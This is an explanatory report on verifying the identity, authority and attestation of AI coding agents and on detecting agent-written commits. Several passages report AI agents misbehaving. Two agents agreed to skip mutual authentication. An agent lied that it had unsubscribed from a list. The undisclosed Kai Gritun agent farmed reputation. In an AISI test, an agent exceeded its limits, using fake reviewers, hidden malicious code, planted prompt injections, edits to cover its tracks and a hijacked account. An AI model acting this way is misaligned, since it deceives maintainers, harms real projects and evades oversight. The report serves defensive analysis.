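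Passing rights from one agent to another also does not ensure that the full task is passed on. The coding agent may give its sub-agent only part of Bob's request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that the resulting action is then authenticated but no longer connected to what Bob authorised. *SARC* (2026) therefore requires the first agent's log to include the second agent's full record instead of a summary such as "the agent decided X".

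### Who issues the authority and when someone checks it

In Token Exchange, a server issues the authority. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, have the user sign it. They build on OpenID Connect and use three tokens:

- The user's ID token, which a login provider such as Google issues, identifies Bob.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and may list its capabilities and limits.
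- The delegation token refers to the other two, for example by their hashes, and sets out the scope, the expiry time and perhaps an address for checking revocation. Bob signs it.

Bob's signature on a delegation token is meant to prevent forgery and ensure that he knowingly granted the permissions. It can do this only if the agent cannot use his signing key, because otherwise the agent could sign its own token.

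South and colleagues distinguish limiting an agent to certain resources, such as a folder, from limiting it to certain tasks, such as drafting a financial report. They recommend enforcing resource limits through formal rules, because an ordinary program can apply those even after someone has tricked the model. A user could describe the limits in plain English, have a language model translate them into rules, and review the result. South and colleagues concede that the user may miss errors and that a malicious instruction could produce broader rules than the user intended, and they leave testing such translations to future work. They also warn that the login provider would learn which services the user's agent visits.

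Their legal argument for signed delegation concerns apparent authority, the doctrine that can bind a principal to an agent's acts if a reasonable outsider would have thought the principal had authorised them. Outsiders who could check a delegation would rely less on appearances. How courts will apply the doctrine to AI agents is uncertain, though the paper cites a case in which Air Canada was held responsible for what its chatbot told a customer.

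Other designs authorise a single action just before it happens. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the payments company ChainIT, describes a design in which an agent may propose a payment but cannot execute it alone. A separate system hashes the exact transaction, including the payee and amount, checks it against policy, and requires a person's approval if the payment exceeds the agent's limits. It then reserves the money, so that two simultaneous requests cannot spend the same budget, and issues a credential that works once. The payment system checks this credential as it pays, and if anyone has changed the payee, the hash no longer matches. The same method would suit package releases, with the hash covering the exact file.

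An early OAuth draft applies a similar idea to any service. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) describes how the service refuses a risky request and returns a signed description of the operation. The agent passes this on, the authorisation server finds the right person to approve the operation, and the agent retries with a token for that operation only. DeCock notes that "human approval" currently often means that the agent asks a question on the user's own screen, and the service cannot verify the answer.

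| Design | Who issues the authority | When someone checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Token Exchange | Authorisation server | At each exchange, and when the service receives the token |
| South and colleagues | The user, by signing | When the service receives the request |
| Senarath and Dissanayaka | Authorisation server, with the user's consent | At consent, and when the service receives the token |
| *AGENTCAP* | Policy engine, then each delegating agent | At every verification, link by link |
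| Blackburn and colleagues | Control system, with a person's approval where needed | Once, at the moment of payment |
| OAuth challenge draft | Authorisation server, after approval | When the agent repeats the request |

If Bob's employer runs one authorisation server and Alice's code host relies on another, the second server must accept authorisation issued by the first. The IETF has approved a standard for this, called identity chaining. Bob's server issues a short-lived grant addressed to the other server, which checks it and issues a token for its own services. The two organisations still have to trust each other, so this will be more useful between business partners than between strangers in open source. DeCock cites a count of more than 70 drafts proposed to the OAuth group alone, so it is too early to tell which of these designs will last.

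### Two agents that agreed to skip a check

All of these designs assume that the parties follow the protocol. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when language models carry it out. The agents in the study had to authenticate each other by exchanging signed credentials. Ordinary programs did the cryptography, but the models chose each step, following instructions in their prompts.

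In two of the three procedures, one agent also issued a credential to the other once both had proved who they were. The researchers ran each of these two 100 times per model, and the third, authentication between two organisations, 10 times per model. That makes 840 runs for the four OpenAI models the paper names.

In one of 840 runs, an agent failed to authenticate, and the two agents agreed that one-way authentication was enough to issue the credential, even though their prompts required both to authenticate. This is rare, but nobody was trying to cause it, and an attacker could try repeatedly and argue for the exception. It is also hard to detect afterwards, because the credential has a valid signature and looks like any other.

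Ordinary failures were far more common. Even GPT-4.1, which completed two procedures nearly every time, had a low completion rate in the third. Agents lost track of data they had already received, waited indefinitely, or misspelled fields in a credential, which invalidated its signature. These were 2024 and 2025 models, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. The researchers still plan to move the exchange of credentials into ordinary code, which would run each check without leaving that decision to a model.

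### Harm within the granted authority

A token can list each permission correctly and still allow a harmful combination. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read documents and send email, and can therefore send confidential documents to an outsider. In the 2025 incident that Ganesan describes, the agent could read private repositories and open public pull requests, and the attacker needed only those two rights. *Bounded Agents* proposes keeping a history of each session so that the system can refuse the second action after the first. Issuing separate tokens for private and public repositories would be simpler, but it works only if no agent holds both.

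Bob can also approve too much, especially if the agent asks often. South and colleagues suggest reducing this prompt fatigue by using fixed rules for routine cases and asking only about unusual or sensitive ones.

Delegation also doesn't reveal that a malicious issue has steered Bob's agent. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) requires the authority at every step of a chain to trace back to a human grant, but a hijacked agent's request would still meet that requirement. The narrow scope helps because the agent can only propose a backdoor, and someone else has to merge it.

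### Revocation down the chain

Suppose Bob notices at 14:22 that his coding agent is misbehaving and revokes its token. The test agent has a separate token that lasts until 14:30. In Token Exchange, revoking the first token does not revoke the second by default, because the exchange is a single event that leaves no tight link between them. The standard also does not require the new token to expire before the old one. If the server sets no limit, an agent could exchange its token at 14:59 for one that lasts until 15:59.

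A host that checks only signatures and expiry times would even keep accepting the coding agent's own token until 15:00. *AGENTCAP* avoids this by checking every link for revocation at each request, but the verifier then needs current information about all of them. Alternatively, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, an OpenID Foundation specification, lets one service tell others immediately when a session is revoked. According to DeCock, a profile meant to make different implementations work together was open for public review until 25 September 2026.

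Revoking a delegation is more complicated when people share an agent. If Alice and Bob have both delegated to the same test agent, cancelling Bob's delegation should not end Alice's. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a design named VERA that treats delegations as a graph and keeps an agent's access while at least one independent path to the agent remains valid. This is right if Bob has finished his task. But if he revoked his delegation because someone had taken over the agent, the agent can continue to act under Alice's until she revokes hers too.

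Revocation does not undo work the agent has already done. If the host kept the `act` field in its log, Alice can list the agent's pull requests and close them. If the agent had used Bob's own token, she would have to ask Bob which pull requests were his.

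## Proving which software an agent is running

A delegation token shows Alice's code host that Bob authorised an agent to open pull requests, but not which software is presenting the token. Bob may have edited the harness to remove its limits, or malware may have copied the agent's key. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes an agent that presents a valid identifier while running a compromised model on a tampered machine. Remote attestation lets a computer prove to a distant party which program it has loaded, using evidence from the processor instead of from software that the computer's owner could change.

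### How remote attestation works

The processor needs a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area whose memory the operating system and the machine's administrator cannot read. Intel, AMD and Arm all have designs for one, and cloud companies rent them out as "confidential computing". Suppose Bob's agent runs in a TEE, and the code host wants to check it before issuing a token:

1. As the processor loads the agent's program, it computes a hash of it, the measurement *m*.
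2. The program creates a key pair inside the TEE. The code host sends it a random number *n*, so that an old report will not pass.
3. The program asks the processor for a report containing *m*, *n* and a hash of the new public key.
4. The processor signs the report with an attestation key that ordinary software cannot read. A chain of certificates connects this key to the chip's maker or, for Amazon's version, to Amazon.
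5. The code host checks the signature and *n*, and compares *m* with the value it expects.
6. If everything matches, it issues a short-lived token that works only with the new key.

IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* calls the agent's side the attester, its signed report the evidence, and the party that acts on the result the relying party. The relying party can check the evidence itself or leave that to a separate verifier. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, uses both arrangements for its model servers. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, a program on the customer's side checks evidence from AMD machines, and an Intel service checks evidence from Intel machines.

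A key on its own works for any program that obtains it. In the procedure above, the private key stays inside the TEE unless the measured program exports it, so a thief who copies Bob's disk doesn't get a usable key. If Bob changes one line of the harness, *m* changes and step 5 fails. A service that issues workload identities could run the same check before issuing one. *Kettle* (2026) does something similar for builds, replacing a project's release signing key with the processor's attestation key. Users then have to trust the chip and its maker, but not the build host or the registry.

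*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of this evidence depends on the TEE's design, the maker's attestation service and an up-to-date list of expected values. Researchers have also extracted keys from TEEs, and *Kettle* excludes attackers who physically probe the machine from its threat model. That exclusion is especially important if the agent runs on Bob's own laptop, because Alice wants to check Bob and he has the hardware. The evidence is more convincing when a cloud company runs the machine.

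### Which parts of an agent it covers

| Part of Bob's agent | Whether someone can check it against an expected value |
|---|---|
| Harness | Yes, by hashing the program |
| Tool list and policy | Yes, if they are part of the measured files |
| Standing instructions | Yes, by hashing the text |
| Model on the same machine | Yes, by hashing the weights, if the hardware can protect the model while it runs |
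| Model behind a company's interface | Only if the company attests its own servers |
| Bob's request and the text the agent reads | No, because they differ every time |

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) checks the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt before each run, and blocks the run if any of them has changed. One program makes these comparisons without signed reports. That is enough when one organisation runs both the agent and the check, but Alice would need a signature because Bob's machine produces the measurement.

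In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets outsiders check which guardrail, a filter for unsafe or false answers, an agent is using. They ran an OpenClaw agent in Amazon's trusted execution environment (TEE), inside a public wrapper program that passes everything through the guardrail. The processor measures the wrapper and the guardrail but not the developer's own agent, which the wrapper loads afterwards as a secret. Each answer comes with a signed report containing this measurement and a hash of the input and answer, so a user can detect a changed guardrail or a changed answer. The check caught all 210 simulated attacks.

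The trusted execution environment (TEE) made guardrail checks and answers 25% to 38% slower. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for a small ordinary one, because the whole system has to fit in protected memory. The slowdown and the price seem acceptable. But the content filter caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and a developer can study the public filter to find ways around it, so Jin and colleagues warn against presenting proof of which software is running as proof of safety.

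They also warn that an agent able to run arbitrary commands inside the TEE could bypass the guardrail. To prevent this, they let developers load only prompts, not executable code. A coding agent cannot work under that rule because it has to run tests and install packages. Its harness would have to run those commands separately from the guardrail and the key. Keeping the protected program small also makes it easier to judge. Arni (2025), writing for a build service, calls attestation very convincing when the virtual machine contains barely more than a kernel and one program.

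### Models behind a company's interface

Most coding agents send their prompts to a model company's servers, and measuring Bob's machine doesn't show what software those servers run. Some companies now attest their servers. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists Apple, Google and Meta as having such systems in production. Cohere added one in September 2026, and OpenAI began a pilot with a small group of business customers in November, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026).

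These systems are meant to keep the customer's data private from the company, so they give the evidence to the customer. Alice could rely on it indirectly if Bob's harness refused to send prompts to an unattested server and she had evidence that he was running that harness. She would also need to know which software the server's measurement represents. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere plans to publish its serving software so that auditors can examine it. By contrast, *OpenPcc* (2026) describes the assurances of Google's system as difficult to verify.

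Attested servers have also come under suspicion. In a 2026 test, the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone using them. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenRouter, which forwards prompts to many providers, then disconnected three of them. One was apparently Phala, which runs models only in TEEs. This does not prove that the protected hardware failed, because a prompt can also leak before reaching it.

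In November 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, an open-source method for the narrower task of proving which model wrote an answer. Constantin (2026) describes it as "intermediate progress" in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

### Verifiable execution traces

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) accepts that outsiders cannot inspect a model company's servers and focuses on the host, the party whose computer runs the harness. It assumes that the host is fully dishonest and may swap the model, alter inputs, invent outputs or hide outputs it dislikes, but cannot break standard cryptography. This threat is realistic, since some developers have impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for money. The paper assumes that the model company and other outside services behave correctly.

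An Agent Identity Document lists the model, the tools and the method for checking each one, and its hash serves as the agent's ID. While working, the agent produces an execution trace:

τ = ((*y*₀, *T*₀), (*y*₁, *T*₁), …, (*y*ₙ, *T*ₙ))

Here *y* is the model's text at each step, and *T* contains the tool calls with their inputs and results. A verifier accepts a message only if it appears in a valid trace, as the agent's text or as an input to a tool. Each step has its own proof, and the trace is only as secure as the weakest proof.

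For model calls, the main method is a notarised web connection, which they call a Web Proof:

1. The host and an independent notary jointly open an encrypted connection to the model company's server. Neither can complete it alone, and only the host can read the contents.
2. The notary signs a commitment to the transcript, a short value that fixes the contents without revealing them.
3. The host discloses the parts needed for checking and keeps the rest hidden, such as its API key.
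4. The verifier checks the notary's signature and confirms that the request has the form the identity document prescribes.

A cheaper alternative sends the traffic through a proxy inside a TEE, which signs a record of it but also sees it in plain text. The paper measured both with small messages, a 500-byte request and a 1-kilobyte reply. The table gives the average time per message in seconds:

| Model | Direct | TEE proxy | Notarised, 1st message | Notarised, 32nd message |
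|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 |

By the 32nd message the slowdown exceeds threefold for four of the five models, although the paper describes it as typically below that. The slowdown grows because each request contains the whole conversation so far. The conversation is only about 48 kilobytes after 32 exchanges, and the notaries in the test handled at most 64 kilobytes each way per connection. A coding agent that has read a few source files would often send more than that in one request. Grigor and colleagues suggest summarising older messages to keep the conversation short. Purely mathematical proofs are much further from practical use, taking about 15 seconds for each output of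 a network with only 61,000 parameters.

In one demonstration, a trading agent submits a trace with every decision. Notarised decisions took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 through the proxy. The agent used notarisation for the model, to keep prompts secret, and the proxy for public market prices.

A notarised reply shows what the company's server sent but not which model produced it. The host can run the agent repeatedly and publish the answer it prefers, or reuse an old proof, because the scheme doesn't check that proofs are fresh. Anyone who steals the notary's key can forge transcripts. Web Proofs cover only web services, so the file edits and test runs that make up most of a coding agent's work would need a TEE on the machine that performs them.

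*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that a third party record what an agent does, because a hijacked agent or a dishonest operator can falsify its own logs. For pull requests, the code host already keeps an independent record, but only of the finished change.

### NVIDIA's monitoring hardware

An attestation made at startup can become outdated while the agent runs. NVIDIA's platform for AI agents, announced in September 2026, monitors them continuously with two layers. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* describes the software layer, a sandbox with a supervisor outside it that checks each request and adds the real credentials only after approval. The second layer, Sentry, runs on a separate processor, BlueField-4, which controls the machine's only path to the model (NVIDIA, 2026).

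Sentry decrypts the agent's traffic and checks it against the operator's rules. It also reads the main computer's memory from outside, which according to NVIDIA's documentation lets it report new processes and hashes of running programs, among other things. The rules can require particular hashes, and the separate processor keeps attested records for investigators. According to NVIDIA (2026), it can cut off an agent within milliseconds.

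This check is more thorough than a measurement at loading time, because replacing the harness an hour later would also change a hash. But the design is for data centres, and its records go to the operator's own security systems, so it would help Bob's employer control his agent but give Alice nothing to check. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes the hardware monitoring as optional, and *Avec OpenShell, Nvidia applique la logique « zero trust » aux agents IA* (LeMagIT, 2026) calls the cost and management effort of the software's reference design considerable.

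### True reports that do not help

Suppose Bob's agent passes every check and then reads an issue whose title instructs it to install a malicious package, as happened with Cline's issue-sorting agent. The harness, tools and standing instructions still have the expected hashes, because the malicious text arrived later as ordinary input. Attestation can't detect that text because it compares something with a value known in advance, and nobody can list every acceptable issue title. If the agent follows the instruction, a verifiable trace of its actions will also be valid, since the agent did take them. The trace would still give an investigator a copy of the malicious text that the host could not have rewritten.

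*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) instead proposes attesting whether the actions of agents on large computing clusters fit limits derived from their authorised jobs. This could catch Bob's agent if its job was to fix a date format and it began reading cloud credentials. It would probably miss a backdoor in the date code, because the job requires editing that file.

The other case is a person who runs an unmodified agent for a bad purpose. Someone like Jia Tan could have used a fully attested agent for the ordinary contributions that earned trust in the xz project. Those requests would have been harmless, so the agent would have had no reason to refuse them, even under a measured policy against writing malware. Jia Tan could then have written the malicious commits by hand. The commits would have lacked the agent's signature, but a maintainer has no reason to be suspicious when a person's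 own work lacks one.

### Whether anyone asks for it

No package registry or large open-source project appears to require evidence of which software a contributor's agent was running. The closest equivalent is SLSA's *Build Environment track*, a working draft about build machines. Level 1 requires signed provenance for the image the build machine starts from. Level 2 requires the cloud platform to attest that the machine started from that image, and Level 3 requires the evidence to come from hardware. The draft's "build agent" is the program that runs build instructions, not an AI system.

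Even Level 3 leaves open the risk of physical and side-channel attacks (which infer secrets from effects such as timing), and under the track, all software that the build installs at runtime counts as trusted. The TanStack attack would therefore have passed the track's checks, because the poisoned cache reached the machine after it had started. Hostile text similarly reaches an agent after the processor has measured the agent.

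The standards are also incomplete. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) cites a 2025 IETF standard for the tokens that carry attestation claims, but the formats for a verifier's results were still drafts in May 2026. A project that wanted to admit only attested agents would need to keep a list of accepted measurements and add an entry every time a vendor updated its harness.

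## Agents that do not declare themselves

Every scheme described so far depends on the agent, or whoever runs it, presenting something to check, such as a token, a signed identifier or a report from the processor. An agent that works through an ordinary GitHub account presents none of these. People don't need agent credentials, so Alice's code host treats the agent as a person. She can have a complete list of the agents that declared themselves and still not know how many others have sent her code.

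### How agents disclose their part now

An agent's part in a change can show up in three places, and in each of them somebody can leave it out.

| Where | Example | Who can leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| The account | GitHub's Copilot, Devin and Google's Jules commit from their own accounts | Anyone who runs an agent under a personal login |
| A line the tool adds to the commit message | "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | The user, in the tool's settings |
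| A line the project asks for | "Assisted-by: LLM" | The contributor |

Git doesn't check the lines in a commit message, so anyone can add or remove them. Horikawa and colleagues note that Anthropic's Claude Code lets users replace the line that identifies it with any text, and that Cursor, another coding agent, lets users and administrators turn its line off. The editor Visual Studio Code changed its default for naming Copilot as co-author in three consecutive releases, so a missing line may only reflect which version someone had installed. Horikawa and colleagues excluded OpenAI's Codex from their study because they couldn't identify its commits from accounts or message lines.

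Researchers who sort pull requests by account can miss AI use by people with personal accounts. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) examined 6,618 pull requests that a widely used dataset labels as human. In 334 of them (5.0%), the text named an AI tool as co-author or carried a similar mark. The dataset missed these disclosures because the contributors used personal accounts. Nobody has a comparable count for people who disclosed nothing.

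### What project policies achieve

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* requires the person who submits a change to review any AI-generated code in it and take full responsibility. It also asks for disclosure through an "Assisted-by" tag, which at first gave the agent's name and the model's version.

In July 2026 kernel developers argued about whether to keep the tag that discloses AI assistance. Jeff Layton proposed deleting the requirement because many contributors ignored it. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants* also wanted to drop disclosure entirely, because apart from core contributors "most people don't care" and because he disliked turning the project's history into free advertising for AI companies. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer, wanted to keep the tag so that he knows to review a patch as a language model's work. If he suspects that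 someone has left it out, he can ask, and if they lie, "that's on them". The developers settled on a shorter form, and the kernel's documentation now asks only for "Assisted-by: LLM".

Even contributors with no reason to hide their use of AI don't always declare it. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, saw many patches without the disclosure tag and thought that contributors often did not know the rule. He added that their agents don't seem to read the documentation either. In the discussion of *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, he mentioned at least one maintainer who removes the tags before applying patches. Anyone could count the tags in the kernel's history, but The Next Web's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked* noted in September 2026 that nobody had, and that a count would understate AI use.

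Contributors also have reasons to leave the tag out. An honest contributor who adds it invites a stricter review, and another developer in Corbet's conversation expected people to disclose less if tagged patches were received less well. Someone who sends careless patches in bulk has even more reason to omit it. In January 2026, when others wanted the rules to address low-quality AI submissions, Torvalds wrote that "the documentation is for good actors" and that people who send such patches will not label them.

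A ban has the same limit. In April 2026 an agent replied to many messages on the mailing list of a W3C community group that works on digital credentials, although the group already banned bots. According to W3C CCG's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026), one member asked the agent to unsubscribe, and it falsely replied that it had. The chairs needed help from W3C's staff to remove it. Vouched demonstrated its credential scheme for agents at the same meeting, but the scheme would not have helped in this case because nobody had asked the agent for a credential.

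Policies still help maintainers sort the work of people who follow them, who are probably most of the regular contributors whose patches matter most to a project. They also make a false answer a violation, so a maintainer can refuse someone for lying without proving that the code is bad. Horikawa and colleagues suggest that an automated check should require a disclosure line on each commit. If the check made everyone state whether they used an agent, maintainers could distinguish a careless omission from a denial, though they still could not tell whether the denial was true.

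### Kai Gritun

In February 2026 an agent using the name Kai Gritun opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories within two weeks, without disclosing that it was an agent. It then offered the merged pull requests as references.

This could work because the agent's 103 pull requests went to 95 repositories, so at least 87 projects received exactly one. The maintainers of those projects each saw a newcomer with a single patch, which is how most contributors start. The agent opened about seven pull requests a day, far more than a volunteer with a job could prepare properly, but only someone looking across projects, such as GitHub, could easily notice that rate.

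The references were genuine in that maintainers had read and accepted the patches. A merged patch is good evidence that the patch was acceptable. Maintainers also take it as evidence about the contributor, assuming that somebody spent an evening learning the project and might come back. That inference about the contributor fails when a program can produce seven such patches a day. The agent could benefit from it without a false credential or any malicious code. The false contributors in the xz case needed more than two years to build a reputation, while this agent had a list of merged work in two weeks.

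### The AI Security Institute's evaluation

In late July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests what advanced AI models can do, was running a security exercise on a cyber range, a simulated network in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the exercise tested seven models in 122 runs, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

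Gooding reports in *UK Cyber Test*, drawing on AISI's technical account, that the most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. The agent, running on Mythos 5, searched the internet for terms from the fictional network. Chance matches led it to two real developers and a real open-source project unrelated to the test. It wrongly concluded that getting code into that project would give it access to the simulated network.

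The agent opened a pull request that hid malicious code behind what looked like an ordinary bug fix. It researched the maintainers and invented several people. It used a second GitHub account to pose as an independent user who had reviewed the change and found it safe, and sent messages under other false names urging the maintainer to merge and release the change. It also planted instructions meant for other people's coding agents.

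Another GitHub user noticed malicious instructions in a related issue, ran the code in an isolated container and warned the maintainer. The agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer concluded that the change contained malware and closed the pull request. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, though it says that several came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on people being alert.

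The test conditions differed from ordinary use in ways that matter:

- AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access, so this was not an escape from the test environment.
- It had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, which the public cannot do.
- It had not told the agents which uses of the internet were off limits.
- In the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, an error in the prompt put the intended way into the network out of bounds, so the agent had reason to think that the task had no permitted solution.

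AISI does not think the error fully explains the behaviour, because in some runs agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed. It warns that it saw only a few events, under very specific conditions, and can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity, so they were not independent incidents.

It is also unclear what the agent believed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged that GitHub was "genuinely real", but it seems to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise. According to the technical report, which Willison quotes, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. This matters for judging the model's intentions, but it made no difference to the maintainer, because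 the reviewer was false either way.

Disclosure rules assume that somebody knows what there is to disclose, but here the operator did not. AISI learned of the pull request on 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. A contributor who promised in good faith to declare all AI work could be in the same position if their agent opened an account without their knowledge.

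The accounts also did not match agents one to one, so counting accounts would have given the wrong number of both reviewers and agents. One agent ran several accounts to look like several people. In other runs, agents found an access token that an earlier agent had left in public and used it to take over that agent's account, so several agents shared it. GitHub later suspended that account, and Mythos 5 appealed while posing as a human.

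AISI is now adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. These are measures for operators, and a maintainer can't impose them on a stranger's agent. The remaining question is whether a maintainer can tell from the work itself that an agent produced it.

### Detecting agents from their work

Maintainers already try to judge whether AI wrote a contribution by looking at it. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 people endorsed his comment. The contributor said that AI had helped only with autocompletion. The commits were not marked as an agent's work, and the available evidence does not show who was right.

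Three studies from 2026 tried to do better with trained classifiers. Their headline figures look hard to reconcile.

| | Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* | AgenTag | Horikawa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which of five agents made this pull request? | Did an agent or a person make this pull request? | Did an agent or a person make this commit? |
| Test data | 33,580 agent pull requests, none from people | Equal numbers from agents and people | 2.7 million commits, 5.9% of them from agents |
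| Agents' marks removed first | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result | F1 of 0.972 | F1 of 0.85 from title and description | AUC of 0.859, precision of 0.332 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that really come from agents. Recall is the share of the agents' items that the detector flags. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A weighted F1 is the average of each class's F1 score, weighted by class size. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen agent commit scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

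The first study included no human pull requests, so its 97.2% result does not show how well the classifier detects undeclared agents, although the study recommends it for that purpose. The classifier would attribute even a pull request written by a person to one of the five agents. It also relied partly on lines in which tools identify themselves. Its most important feature was the share of commit messages with more than one line, and in AgenTag, Ghaleb found that these self-identifying lines inflate that share. For Devin, it was 0.84 with the lines and 0.28 without. Removing them had little effect on classification, since a similar classifier on the cleaned data still scored 0.954 at telling agents apart.

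### What the figures mean for 10,000 commits

The other two studies do examine whether an agent or a person did the work, and they differ mostly in how many agents were in the test. In 10,000 commits with the 5.9% agent share that Horikawa and colleagues observed, agents would have made 590 and people 9,410.

1. The best detector's recall was 0.497, so it flags 0.497 × 590 ≈ 293 of the agents' commits and misses 297.
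2. Its precision was 0.332, so those 293 are about a third of everything it flags, which makes 293 / 0.332 ≈ 883 flags.
3. The remaining 883 − 293 = 590 flags fall on commits labelled human.

The detector wrongly flags only 590 of 9,410 human commits, or 6.3%. That is a modest error rate, but there are sixteen times as many human commits as agent ones, so the mistakes outnumber the hits two to one. If *r* is recall, *f* the share of human commits wrongly flagged and *s* the agent share, then

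precision = *r s* / (*r s* + *f* (1 − *s*))

Keeping *r* and *f* fixed and changing only the agent share gives very different results for the same detector:

| Agent share | Agents' commits flagged | Human commits flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 621 | 7% |
| 5.9% | 293 | 590 | 33% |
| 20% | 994 | 502 | 66% |
| 50% | 2,485 | 313 | 89% |

AgenTag's 0.85 comes from a test under the same conditions as the last row. Suppose it correctly classifies 85% of agent pull requests and 85% of human ones. Among 10,000 pull requests with a 5.9% agent share, it would correctly flag 502 from agents and wrongly flag 1,412 from people, a precision of 26%. The agent share of pull requests may differ from that of commits, but the two studies do not conflict.

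Horikawa and colleagues' data show that weighted F1 can mislead. On a balanced sample, their best detector reached a weighted F1 of 0.780, close to what AgenTag achieved from commit messages alone, but its precision was 0.169 when agent commits made up their real share of the data. Another detector, with a precision of 0.332, has a weighted F1 of 0.919 on the full data because human commits dominate the average and most of them are easy to classify correctly. Its F1 for the agent class alone is about 0.40.

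In one part of the study, the researchers trained a detector on commits from June 2025, fixed its threshold and ran it on every later month until August 2026. Claude Code's share of the test commits grew from 0.3% to 10.8%, and the detector's precision on them rose from 0.028 to 0.320. Precision rose because there were more agent commits to find, not because the detector had become better at ranking commits. It never caught more than 9.1% of the agent commits in any month.

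### What the detectors recognise

Most of the signal for detecting agents is in how they describe a change. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code commit message has 73 words, compared with 10 for people's. Using only the code change reduced the AUC from 0.859 to 0.716. For Claude Code, it fell from 0.860 to 0.600 when the comparison was limited to commits of similar size from the same repository, language and month. Ghaleb also found that code was the weakest evidence, although research on telling human programmers apart relies mainly on code style.

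A detector of this kind is fitted to the habits of particular tools in a particular period. When Horikawa and colleagues kept Claude Code out of the training data, their word-based detector, which was their best on known agents, ranked Claude Code's commits barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.524. A second detector ranked them better but caught only 5 in every 1,000 at the threshold chosen on other agents. Project maintainers would face this problem whenever a new agent came out.

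All of these tests used agents that had declared themselves, with the identifying marks removed afterwards. People who hide their use of an agent may use it differently. Some of the 590 apparent mistakes may also be commits by undeclared agents. In AgenTag's data, 5.0% of the supposedly human pull requests disclosed AI use. Among those that the classifier scored above 0.9, 39.1% did, although the classifier could not see the disclosures. So the classifier detected real signs of AI use, and some of its high scores on "human" pull requests were correct.

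Such scores are therefore useful for choosing which commits to read first. If Alice had time for 100 of the 10,000 commits and read those with the highest scores, about 32 would be from agents, compared with 6 in a random selection. She would still miss about 560 agent commits. The scores are not grounds for accusing anyone, and a developer in Corbet's conversation did not want suspicion of AI use to turn into "a witch trial".

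### Trust from familiar behaviour

Long before coding agents, Torvalds argued that trust depended less on signatures than on how people behave. After the 2011 break-in at kernel.org, as Brown recounts, Git's maintainer Junio Hamano suggested letting developers sign each push. Torvalds (2011), in *Fwd*, a mailing-list message, replied that "*real* trust comes from people". He had checked a few signatures because of the break-in, but he trusted most of the work because he had read the commits and emails. He called this an unconscious signature, that of "a person acting like you expect a person to act".

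The remark covers two kinds of judgement, and agents weaken each in a different way. Torvalds could recognise someone he had worked with for years, so an intruder using that person's key would have had to imitate their habits too. He could also tell whether a stranger behaved like somebody who cared about the kernel.

Recognising a colleague by their habits depends on those habits staying much the same. Suppose Alice has written ten-word commit messages for years, and one week they grow to seventy words with neat explanations. In 2011 that might have been a reason to phone her in case her account had been stolen. Now the most likely explanation is that she has started using an agent, and the maintainer has to dismiss the change or call about it every time a colleague adopts a new tool. Horikawa and colleagues found that people's own commit messages also grew longer between 2020 and 2026 in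 the same repositories. An unusual message is therefore weaker evidence of a stolen account than it was, though a familiar style is still some evidence that nothing has changed.

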